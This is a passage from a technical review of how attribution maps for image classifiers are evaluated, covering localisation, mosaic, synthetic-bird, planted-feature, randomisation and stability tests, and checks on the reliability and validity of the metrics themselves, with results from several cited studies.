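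Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, advise against using localisation as a proxy for explanation quality. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, eight attribution methods all scored between 80 and 93 per cent in the pointing game. Within each method, the correlation between hitting the object and doing well on the deletion test ranged from −0.05 to 0.09. These correlations are low partly because about nine in ten explanations hit the object, which leaves little variation to correlate with deletion scores. A more serious objection is that a low correlation doesn't show which of the two metrics is flawed.

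Localisation metrics are reasonable when the goal is to find objects, or when there is separate evidence that the network relies on the object, such as answers that stay the same when the background changes. In a crowded photograph, the pointing game also tests whether the map for "dog" differs from the map for "bicycle", whereas a centred blob is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues made a harder subset in which the object was small and another class was present. On it, the score for always pointing at the centre fell from 69.5 to 42.6 per cent, while their contrastive method still reached 72.3.

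### Mosaics of several photographs

A mosaic test uses a whole photograph, rather than a box around the object, as the region where attribution should fall. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, build on an earlier score called Focus. They arrange four images in a 2 × 2 grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and compute the attribution map for the target class. Positive values should fall on the two target images and negative values on the other two. This improves on a box because, if a network recognises huskies by the snow, positive values on snow in the husky photographs count as correct.

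The scores are named after measures used to evaluate classifiers. Suppose a map assigns a total of 6 positive and 1 negative attribution to the target images, and 2 positive and 3 negative to the others.

- Precision is the share of positive value on the target images, 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75.
- Sensitivity is the positive share of what the target images receive, 6/(6 + 1) = 0.86.
- Specificity is the negative share of what the other images receive, 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

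A map that ignores the class scores about 0.5 on precision, and Integrated Gradients did not score much higher. LIME had the best average precision on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet mosaics, but on the smaller network VGG11 it came fifth and Grad-CAM came first. Precision was the only score available for Grad-CAM and LIME because they produced only positive values in this study. Negative values were a weak point everywhere, and no method's average specificity on the ResNet-50 reached 0.6. B-cos, a type of network designed so that its own computation supplies the map, had high precision but specificity near 0, because it produced almost no negative values. Its weights differ from those of the ordinary networks, so its scores aren't strictly comparable.

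The answer here is plausible but not guaranteed, because a network can find evidence for one class in a photograph of another. Fresz and colleagues tested this with mosaics of two similar breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, and precision was much lower than on mosaics of cats and sports cars. Faithful maps should also have lower precision on the dogs, because the two breeds look so similar. We can therefore learn little about the attribution methods from the low score. Maps for the husky network would lose points in the same way if one of the other photographs contained snow.

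Mosaics also differ from the single-scene images the networks were trained on. ResNet-50 ranked the class that filled two of the four tiles first for 63 per cent of the ImageNet mosaics, but VGG11 did so for only 35 per cent and left it outside the top five in about two cases out of five. A map that highlights the other tiles may therefore accurately reflect the network's failure to recognise the target class. Fresz and colleagues recommend reading the scores together with the network's accuracy. They also note that a method could exploit the scoring, because a map with a single bright pixel on a target image gets a perfect score.

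*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) closes the main gap. As Fresz and colleagues describe it, the paper's version of the test gives each tile its own output stage, so the score for a class can depend on only one tile. Any attribution outside that tile is then definitely an error. However, the test requires a network with unusual wiring, and it gives only part of the right answer, because it rules out three tiles without establishing which pixels matter in the fourth.

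### Birds with removable parts

Computer-generated images allow a finer answer. Hesse and colleagues, whose single-deletion score blanks patches of real photographs, had tried the same idea a year earlier in FunnyBirds (2023). This benchmark contains rendered images of 50 imaginary bird species that differ in their beaks, eyes, wings, feet and tails. A program draws each scene, so it can redraw the scene without the beak and leave no hole to fill. The network is also trained on images of birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to it.

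The main test removes one part of the bird at a time and records how far the class score falls. It then adds up the map's values within each part and checks whether the two rankings of the parts agree. This requires no assumption that the network looks at the bird, because the test measures each part's effect on the same network that the map explains. Another test removes background objects to find those that don't affect the output, then checks whether the map gives them little weight. Hesse and colleagues tried 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found different weaknesses in different methods.

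The guarantee covers the effect of removing a whole part from an otherwise complete bird. If the beak and tail are each enough to identify the species, a map that credits both will look wrong, as with the dog's two ears. The test also doesn't check whether a map marks the right pixels within a wing. Real photographs have fur, shadows and clutter but no agreed list of parts, so a method that separates five clean shapes may do badly on photographs.

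### Features planted in the data

Sometimes an experimenter can force a network to use a feature. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) edit the images and reassign the labels so that the original content no longer predicts the label well. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether each photograph is labelled 0 or 1, and every photograph labelled 1 gets a small mark in the corner. A classifier can then do better than 50 per cent on new photographs only by using the mark.

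The network's accuracy puts a lower limit on how often it uses the mark. If it uses the mark on a share q of the photographs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is at most q + (1 − q)/2. A network with 90 per cent accuracy must therefore use the mark on at least 80 per cent of photographs. An attribution method whose maps regularly fail to highlight the corner is wrong about such a network, whatever else the maps highlight. Using tests of this type, Zhou and colleagues found several deficiencies in common attribution methods.

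The coin-toss example also shows where the guarantee runs out. For a photograph labelled 0, the evidence is that the corner has no mark, and it isn't obvious what a map should highlight to express an absence. The planted feature is also far stronger than the cues that networks usually find for themselves. A method that detects one overwhelming shortcut may miss a weak one that works together with ten others. (Whether people notice planted faults when they look at the maps is a separate matter, for which the evidence comes from experiments with users.)

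In *XAI-Units*, a software package for testing attribution methods, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) plant a background instead of a mark. They paste geometric shapes or dinosaurs onto textures and train small networks to identify the foreground object. In the balanced version, every shape appears equally often on every texture, so the texture doesn't help identify the shape. In the imbalanced version, some shapes appear more often on certain textures. The score is the share of the attribution map that falls on the shape.

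For a convolutional network, three attribution methods put 94 to 96 per cent of the map on the shape in the balanced version, but only 50 to 53 per cent in the imbalanced one. The maps evidently responded to the shortcut, but nobody knows the correct share for the imbalanced version, so the test can't show whether 50 per cent was too high or too low. For a vision transformer, the share in the balanced version was only 68 to 71 per cent. A network trained on balanced data gains nothing by using the texture but may still use it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer relies more on the background, since nothing in its design favours neighbouring patches, but less accurate maps would produce the same figure.

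### Networks built to behave in a known way

The only way to be sure what a network does is to write its weights by hand. Most of Lee and colleagues' package consists of small handwritten networks, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test checks one function. They work on tables of numbers, not images. In one, the output is a plain weighted sum. In another, one input cancels the effect of a second, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a fever drug. In a third, the weight of one input depends on another, as when a lender weighs salary differently for old and young borrowers. In a fourth, a value of zero is meaningful, as with a heart rate of 0.

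The table shows the average squared error of five methods on the hand-built networks (lower is better). Shapley sampling estimates SHAP values by adding features in random orders.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs | Meaningful zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
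| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

Every method handled the weighted sum. Gradient times Input failed on the meaningful zero because it multiplies the gradient by the input, so an input of zero gets no attribution. It can't highlight a black ball for the same reason. Cancellation hurt the gradient methods because it pushed units inside the network to zero, where the derivative vanishes and both inputs get no attribution. Shapley sampling detected more of the conflict because it tries many combinations of inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear model to a nonlinear function.

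The column for interacting inputs needs more careful interpretation. Lee and colleagues calculated the expected values by setting inputs to a reference, usually zero, and recording the change, which is one of several conventions. A SHAP-style method splits the effect of an interaction between the inputs involved, so some of its "error" here may only reflect the different convention, as with the function min(x₁, x₂).

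Hand-built networks are very useful for finding bugs. DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference image back through the network, should ignore inputs that raise all class scores equally. When the version in a popular software library was tested for this, it had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the failure to a normalisation step that the library applied in the wrong place, and correcting it reduced the error to 0. A user who saw the same failure on photographs would probably have blamed the method or the network.

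The scores transfer less well. When Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks, the error of Integrated Gradients on cancelling inputs fell from 0.175 to 0.060. They think training spreads the conflict over many units, so that fewer derivatives vanish. A score that changes this much between two networks doing nearly the same job on ten or twenty numbers is a weak guide to a ResNet-50 with 150,000 inputs.

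### Scrambling the network's weights

Some tests check only one property that any good map must have, such as dependence on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the map with the original after each step. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the lowest layers, and they looked rather like the output of an edge detector.

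That result strongly influenced the field. According to work that Vandersmissen and Oramas cite, Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image because it alters the rule for sending signals backwards. *Score-CAM* left Guided Backpropagation out of its comparison of localisation scores on the grounds that it behaves like an edge detector. Authors still run the randomisation test on new methods. *SVD-Fusion CAM* includes it because a method could score well on both localisation and deletion even if its output depends little on the network.

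The dispute since then has been over how to measure the change. Suppose randomisation flips the sign of every value in a map. The rank correlation between the original and flipped values is −1, the largest change this measure can show. If the researcher takes absolute values first, as is done for many heatmaps, the two maps are identical. The structural similarity index (SSIM), another common choice, compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows and produces different results again.

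The image can also make two maps look alike even when the attribution method is sound. On a white digit with a black background, Gradient times Input is zero on every black pixel whatever the weights are, so its map looks like the digit before and after randomisation. Yet this method is exactly right for a classifier that is a weighted sum. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued along these lines that some of Adebayo and colleagues' verdicts reflected their choice of tasks more than the attribution methods.

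Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) added two objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, when only the upper layers are randomised, the lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and those parts are likely to influence the randomised network's output too. A faithful map of that network should therefore resemble the original map to some degree. Second, a method that outputs fresh random noise every time gets an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Most of these researchers had helped to develop LRP, which tends to do poorly on the test, so they had an interest in the outcome, although anyone can check the point about noise.

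A later version of the test avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Klotz and colleagues, who use it on satellite images, give the formula

(ξ(map of the random network) − ξ(map of the trained network)) / ξ(map of the trained network)

where ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram, a measure of how varied its values are. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3 when the weights become random, the score is 0.5. Random noise is equally varied both times and scores about 0, which removes the embarrassment. But a histogram ignores position. Someone could take Grad-CAM's maps, shuffle their pixels into a meaningless order, and get exactly Grad-CAM's score.

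Klotz and colleagues also describe a test that leaves the weights unchanged and compares the maps for two classes, on the assumption that they should differ. However, the maps should be similar if the network uses the same evidence for both classes, such as the sea for "ship" and "harbour".

### Small changes to the image

Another partial answer is that a map should stay much the same when the image barely changes. This holds only if the network's answer stays the same too. When a little noise turns "husky" into "wolf", a faithful map may have to change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore discard every pair of images for which the predicted class differs. They change the images in five ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, extra brightness, noise and heavy JPEG compression. The score for a pair is the average of three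 numbers:

- the SSIM of the two maps
- their rank correlation ρ, rescaled as (ρ + 1)/2
- the overlap of their 100 highest values, as the number in both sets divided by the number in either.

Grad-CAM was the most stable of four methods on every combination of network and dataset. Its average score on ImageNet was 0.72, against 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for a gradient-based variant of SHAP and 0.33 for LIME. On two of the score's three components, Grad-CAM got 0.97 for its ranking of the pixels but only 0.31 for the overlap of its highest values. The ranking component is rescaled so that two unrelated maps get 0.5, which raises every method's score. If the published figures follow the formula, the 0.60 for Integrated Gradients on this component corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.2.

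Several features of the set-up favour coarse maps. The suite compares the maps from before and after a rotation pixel by pixel, without rotating the second one back. If the image rotates by 15 degrees and the map correctly rotates with it, the map loses points. Grad-CAM loses fewer because its 7 × 7 grid has cells 32 pixels wide. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small disturbances.

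The filter removed nearly all the pairs for some kinds of change. On average, only 0.1 per cent survived the shift of 20 pixels, and about 1 per cent survived the brighter images and the compression. Some of this loss comes from the networks. For one of the three datasets, the researchers attached a new output layer that they seem never to have trained, so its predictions meant little. The survival rates are also inconsistent. The average for ImageNet is 63.3 per cent, but the highest rates reported for the five changes average only 41 per cent. Grad-CAM's lead is large enough that it may well hold up, but the finer comparisons between kinds of change are weak evidence. The principle behind the filter is still sound, and most earlier stability benchmarks did not apply it.

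### Why a pass proves so little

Fresz and colleagues say that failing such a check reveals a problem, but passing one isn't enough for trust. This is because each check tests a property that good maps share with many useless ones. For example, a fixed blob is perfectly stable, and random noise scores well on a test of whether the map changes when the model's weights do.

Even a method that ignores the photograph can pass both checks. It could seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and present the same noise as the map for every photograph. Small changes to the image don't alter this map, so it is perfectly stable. Changing the weights replaces it with new noise, so it also passes the original randomisation test. A mosaic would reveal the failure, because the map's precision would be about 0.5.

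Even a failure counts against a method only if the test was fair. Guided Backpropagation's failure is convincing because its maps of ordinary photographs barely changed when the upper layers, which decide between the classes, were random. Failing on a digit against a black background, or losing points because the map followed a rotated dog, would not be a good reason to reject a method.

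## Checking whether a metric gives repeatable and meaningful scores

Random noise and a fixed blob can each pass a check designed to identify good attribution maps, so a metric needs testing before anyone uses it to choose an attribution method. Similarly, psychologists can't look inside a person to see whether a questionnaire measures anxiety correctly, but they can at least check whether different examiners get the same result for the same person. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to attribution metrics.

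### Photographs as examiners

One way to check whether a metric is repeatable is to apply every attribution method to the same network on each photograph, score the results with the metric, and compare the rankings across photographs. If the metric is fully consistent, it ranks the methods in the same order on every photograph.

Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement between rankings from different photographs, and Dₑ is the disagreement that random rankings would produce. An alpha of 1 means the rankings are the same on every photograph, and 0 means they agree no more than chance. With many photographs, alpha is the average rank correlation between pairs of photographs.

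Suppose there are only two methods, A and B, and A beats B on a share p of the photographs. Two randomly chosen photographs then give different rankings with probability 2p(1 − p), while random rankings would differ half the time. This gives α = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)². If A wins on 90 per cent of photographs, alpha is 0.64. Researchers often call an alpha below 0.65 unreliable, which is a demanding standard in this case.

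Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for all 10,000 test images. They used gradient saliency, Gradient times Input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score backwards through the network much as LRP does. They also used an edge detector as a dummy map. They scored the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each order. They also scored them with Faithfulness Estimate, the correlation between a pixel's value in the map and the drop in output when only that pixel changes.

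| Metric | Alpha, mean-colour fill-in | The same without the edge detector | Alpha, random-colour fill-in | The same without the edge detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AOPC, most relevant pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Alpha never exceeded 0.48. It rose as more pixels were removed, in the best case from 0.29 after 20 pixels to 0.48 after 100, but it was levelling off by then. Even the 0.48 is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared as well as on the metric, and adding an obviously bad method can raise it.

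The two removal orders also gave opposite rankings. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, either Gradient times Input or SHAP ranked highest, depending on the values that replaced the removed pixels. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient times Input ranked last. A user who relied only on the second test would have preferred the edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, to most of the attribution methods.

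Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an edge detector gives low values to large areas of plain colour, and replacing part of a blue sky with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Second, Gradient times Input and SHAP produce negative values, so the least-relevant-first test starts with their most negative pixels. Both methods did worse than a random order on these images, but better than a random order on the 1,600 images that the network classified with a confidence of 0.8 or less.

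To check whether two metrics measure the same thing, Tomsett and colleagues took one attribution method at a time and correlated its scores on the two metrics across images. A high AOPC score is good when the pixels ranked most relevant are removed first, but bad when those ranked least relevant are removed first. For SHAP, the correlation between these two AOPC scores was 0.77, so the images on which its maps looked best on one test were mostly those on which they looked worst on the other. This is probably because some images are fragile, meaning that the class score collapses whichever pixels are removed. AOPC scores for different attribution methods were also correlated across images, by up to 0.67 on average, as one would expect if fragility strongly affected the scores.

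These results all come from one small network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues say the results show problems that such metrics can have but don't necessarily always have, and they advise users to repeat the checks on their own network and data.

### A stable average and the next image

A metric can rank methods differently from image to image and still give a stable average. Suppose method A scores 0.01 higher than method B on average over 1,000 images, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images. The standard error of the average difference is 0.10/√1,000, or 0.0032, so the gap is about 3.2 standard errors. A would almost certainly have the higher average again on another 1,000 images.

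The chance that A wins on a single new image depends on the spread of 0.10, not on the number of images already tested. If the differences follow a normal distribution, A wins on only 54 per cent of images, which is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.1. Alpha for these two methods is then (2 × 0.54 − 1)², or less than 0.01. To win on 90 per cent of images, A would need an average lead of about 0.13.

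Someone who has to pick one method for thousands of images may reasonably argue that only the average matters. Alpha can also be low because the most faithful method really does differ between images. Grad-CAM might be more faithful on photographs with one large object and Integrated Gradients on photographs with thin structures, in which case even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues say that a valid metric has to be reliable. This is right if reliability means that measuring the same map twice gives the same score, but a valid metric doesn't have to produce the same ranking on every photograph.

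The reply works for choosing a default method, but a doctor looking at one scan wants to know whether this map is faithful, and a method's 54 per cent record is nearly useless for that. An average also depends on the mix of images. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied by class, with frogs doing better than other classes on two of the three scores and worse on the third, so a collection with more frogs could rank a different method first. And with enough images, even a gap of 0.0003, which no user would notice, becomes statistically significant.

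A stable average score doesn't show that a metric is valid either. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores were very narrow, but the two removal orders gave opposite rankings of the methods.

Fresz and colleagues applied the same scheme to their mosaics and got better results. For precision, the share of positive value that falls on the target images, alpha over eight attribution methods was 0.71 on ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet-50 and 0.56 with VGG11. With the ResNet-50, it rose to 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars but fell to 0.25 on mosaics of two similar dog breeds, where VGG11 gave 0.14. The low figures are unsurprising, since there is little to rank when the evidence for both breeds is almost the same. Fresz and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent enough to help a user choose a method, but no single score is enough because different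 scores usually produced different rankings.

### Maps that should lose

A metric can give repeatable scores and still reward the wrong thing. Dummy maps can reveal this because we know in advance roughly how they should score. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared nine real attribution methods with three dummy maps: random values, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They scored all twelve with 14 metrics on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, using another ResNet-50.

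How well a dummy map should score depends on the metric. The blob should rank first on the stability metrics, and it did on two of the three. The edge detector ranked among the best methods on the third, Local Lipschitz Estimate, even though small disturbances create new edges and so change its map. Random values did well on randomisation tests, as expected.

All three dummy maps should do badly on faithfulness metrics, but none of the six metrics consistently ranked all three low across the networks and datasets. The deletion test and a version that removes patches gave random values a good rank on ResNet-50. Another metric, which records how often the class probability rises as pixels are restored in order of increasing importance, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

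A dummy map can beat a real method either because the metric is faulty or because the real method is no better than the dummy. A central blob often covers the object, so it can mark the right pixels by luck and may deserve a higher score than a noisy gradient map. Random values are unrelated to the object's position, so if they beat most of the real methods, scattered holes are probably damaging the image and the metric is counting that damage as lost evidence.

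Stassin and colleagues also compared the metrics with one another using Kendall's τ. Twelve maps make 66 pairs. Without ties, τ = (p − q)/66, where p is the number of pairs that two metrics put in the same order and q is the number they put in opposite orders. The researchers treated a τ above 0.9, which means at most three pairs in opposite orders, as a sign that two metrics may be redundant.

Two complexity metrics, the entropy and the Gini index, agreed best, with a τ between 0.94 and 1.00 in all three set-ups. Neither uses the classifier, and reporting both in effect reports the same result twice. No pair of faithfulness metrics was significantly correlated in all three set-ups, even with the same black fill-in throughout.

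Other studies have used dummy maps to find flaws in particular metrics. Cohen and colleagues tested a metric that crops the image to the smallest rectangle containing the map's top pixels and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The metric couldn't clearly separate random values from real methods on any classifier except a vision transformer. This is because the top 10 per cent of pixels in a random map are spread across the image, so the smallest rectangle around them contains nearly all of it and the classifier makes the same prediction.

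*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd map that outscored leading methods on existing metrics. Such results are easy to produce whenever a metric keeps only the marked region and checks whether the class score stays high, because a map that marks the entire image gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

A random map can also show whether a metric can tell better maps from worse ones in a particular setting. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports deletion tests on 116 test samples for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. Lower scores are better, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

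| Map | Patches set to black | Patches hidden from the transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 (0.348–0.363) | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338–0.356) | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 (0.351–0.366) | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) |

When the removed patches were blacked out, Grad-CAM beat the random map by only 0.008 and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A reader who saw only the real methods' scores could still have ranked them without knowing how close they were to random. When the transformer skipped the removed patches instead, Grad-CAM's lead grew to 0.176. Since the maps and the network were the same, this difference had been hard to detect because the patches were blacked out.

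Poolpol and colleagues give each method its own interval, but all the methods explain the same scans. A hard scan may raise every method's score, and this shared variation widens every interval but does not affect the comparison between methods. An interval computed from the scan-by-scan differences between two methods would usually be narrower and might separate some methods whose own intervals overlap.

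### Disturbing the image and the network

Tomsett and colleagues left out one standard check, repeating the same test, because their methods and network always gave the same output. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) run a similar check with a software package called MetaQuantus. They add imperceptible noise to the image, or multiply the network's weights by random factors very close to 1, so that the predicted class stays the same, then make new maps and score them. A good metric's scores should barely change. In a further test, they add heavy noise or scramble the weights until the predicted class changes, and the scores should then change a lot.

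Four numbers between 0 and 1 summarise the results:

- how similar the scores are after a small disturbance, measured by the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference
- how different the scores are after a large disturbance, measured by 1 minus that p-value
- how often an attribution method keeps its rank on an image after a small disturbance
- how often a map's score gets worse after a large disturbance.

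A metric's overall score is the average of its four component scores. Among the ten metrics compared on ImageNet, overall scores ranged from 0.48 for Faithfulness Correlation to 0.70 for the deletion test. Hedström and colleagues point out that no metric came close to the ideal score of 1.

That ideal is partly unattainable because of how it is defined. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. A metric whose scores change only slightly and randomly under a tiny disturbance would therefore get about 0.5 on the first number, as most of the ten metrics did. Such a metric could score at most about 0.88 overall.

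The figures for rank are more informative. With three attribution methods, a method keeps its rank by chance a third of the time. When the researchers disturbed the images or the weights, the deletion test scored 0.71 and 0.72 in the two versions of the test, while Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.34 and 0.33. After an invisible change, Faithfulness Correlation's ranking of the methods on a single image therefore matched its original ranking no better than a random one would. Faithfulness Correlation removes random groups of pixels, so using more groups per image would probably reduce this instability.

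The tests with large disturbances are harder to interpret. The pointing game almost never gave a worse score after the disturbance (0.20 in one version and 0.03 in the other). Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large objects, since even a scattered map is likely to have its highest pixel on an object that fills the frame. The score is also hit-or-miss, so a map that missed before the disturbance can't score lower after it.

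Scrambling the network poses a deeper problem for faithfulness metrics, because they judge a map against the particular network it explains. A map can be faithful to a scrambled network, so its score need not fall. The deletion curve will still change if the probability of the original class has collapsed before the test removes any pixels. A large change in the score may therefore reflect the change in the network rather than a worse map.

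### Making a map worse on purpose

A more direct test keeps the network and the image fixed and degrades the map by known amounts. In their noise test of F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues used six increasingly noisy versions of each map. Ordinary removal ordered the Grad-CAM maps almost correctly for small ImageNet images, but did much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. The table gives the correlation with the known order when the most important pixels are removed first. A perfect result is −1.00.

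| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared maps | Grad-CAM maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 |

On Grad-CAM maps, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the versions in nearly reverse order, generally scoring noisier maps as more faithful. For ordinary removal, this is probably because noise breaks Grad-CAM's compact regions into scattered pixels, and removing scattered pixels damages a small image more than removing a compact region. Leakage may also have contributed to ROAR's reversal. F-Fidelity did much better but still got part of the order wrong.

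When the tests kept the important pixels and removed the others, all three ordered both sets of maps perfectly. The failures therefore depended on the removal order and the type of map, so a metric that passes with one attribution method can fail with another. Someone who plans to compare Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad should check the metric on degraded maps from both.

Even a perfect result shows only that the metric can detect the coarse difference made by adding noise to a map. Two good attribution methods may differ only in whether they credit the dog's ear or its collar, and the metric may not detect that. The known order also assumes that the original map was good. If Grad-CAM had highlighted the wrong region, adding noise would not have made the map worse and might even have moved some of the attribution to the right region.

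Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object to testing metrics against conditions that a good metric supposedly meets, because researchers don't agree on the conditions. They point out that Tomsett and colleagues found AOPC unreliable, while a later scheme by Hedström and colleagues ranked the closely related pixel-flipping test best of ten. These two findings are compatible, since the best of ten can still be poor. The test that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran on decision trees has a similar weakness, because its reference explanations can also be disputed.

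### Consistent scores for the wrong property

High reliability can mean little, as the most reliable score in these studies shows. On mosaics of two similar dog breeds, Fresz and colleagues report an alpha of 0.98 for sensitivity with the ResNet-50, so the four attribution methods came out in the same order on nearly every mosaic. On the same mosaics, alpha was 0.96 for specificity but 0.24 for precision.

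Both scores depend on how a map splits its values between positive and negative. A method such as B-cos, which rarely produces negative values, gets a sensitivity near 1 and a specificity near 0 on almost any mosaic, whatever the network responds to. The near-perfect agreement therefore probably reflects each method's usual balance of positive and negative values. This balance is a real and repeatable difference between the methods, but it doesn't show how well they explain the network.

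Showing that a metric is valid requires evidence from outside the metric, such as a network with a planted feature, an attribution map degraded by a known amount, or a control that can't have the property being measured. The evidence must also match the claim the metric will be used to support.

### Controls for a benchmark run

Controls take little extra computation when the benchmark needs no retraining, because the same code scores them. Each control below keeps some features of a real attribution map and removes others, so an unexpectedly good score indicates a particular fault.

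| Control | What it keeps | What a good faithfulness score would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pixels, drawn many times | Nothing | Scattered holes are damaging the image |
| Random blocks as large as Grad-CAM's cells | The compact shape of a coarse map | Compact holes are enough to lower the score |
| Edges in the photograph | The outlines, without the classifier | The metric rewards outlines |
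| A blob in the centre | The usual position of the object | Position alone earns most of the score |
| The method's own map for a different photograph | The method's typical texture and layout | The metric responds to the style of the map |
| The method's own map with increasing noise | Less and less of the original | The score should fall at each step |

The fifth control is especially useful for comparing methods that produce very different maps. If Grad-CAM scores 0.60 with the right maps and 0.55 with maps borrowed from other photographs, most of its score comes from the coarse, central blobs in its maps. A pixel-level method that scores 0.50 with the right maps and 0.20 with borrowed ones has a lower score, but its maps contain much more information about each prediction.

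One random map per image isn't enough, because it may happen to score well. Tomsett and colleagues used 100 random orders for every image, which gave them a range of scores to expect from chance. Any attribution method or metric that involves random sampling, such as LIME or Faithfulness Correlation, also needs several runs on the same images, so that readers can separate variation between runs from variation between images.

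For the leading methods, a benchmark should report the average difference in score on the same images, its confidence interval, and the share of images on which the method with the better average also scored better. The number of images needed depends on the smallest gap that would matter. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.10 across images, a gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors with about 400 images, while a gap of 0.002 needs 10,000.

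Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. This works only if each metric has first passed its controls on the network in question. A metric that can't distinguish real maps from random ones adds only noise to the comparison, and averaging it with better metrics makes the overall ranking worse.

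## How the winning method changes with the metric, the model and the dataset

A benchmark result helps someone with a different network or different images only if the methods rank in the same order there. Small studies can't show whether they do, because they use a few metrics on one or two networks. Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), reviewed 18 earlier studies and found that Grad-CAM did well in some and badly in others. They then built LATEC, a benchmark large enough to vary the metric, the network and the data separately.

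### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

LATEC covers 17 methods, three of which work only on transformers because they use attention values. Of its 20 metrics, 11 measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity. The data are ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space. Each kind of data has three datasets and three network designs, which brings the total to 7,560 combinations. Klein and colleagues took the median score for each dataset and network, averaged these medians, and ranked the methods separately on every metric.

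On ordinary images, eight methods each came first on at least one of the 11 faithfulness metrics. The table gives the ranks of seven methods. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over reference images drawn from the dataset, and DeepSHAP similarly averages DeepLIFT over several reference images. IROF is a deletion test that removes whole patches instead of single pixels.

| Method (rank out of 17) | Deletion | Insertion | IROF | ROAD | Faithfulness Correlation | Mean over 11 metrics |
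| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 8 | 10 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Score-CAM | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 12 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 8.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 14.7 |

Grad-CAM and its relatives Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ took the top three places on IROF, but only places 12 to 14 on the ordinary deletion test. Both tests remove the highest-ranked parts of the image and track the class score, so the size of the removed pieces probably explains much of the difference in rank. Guided Backpropagation came first on Faithfulness Correlation and last on ROAD. A paper that reported only Faithfulness Correlation could present it as the best of 17 methods, although its maps barely change when the network's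 upper layers are randomized.

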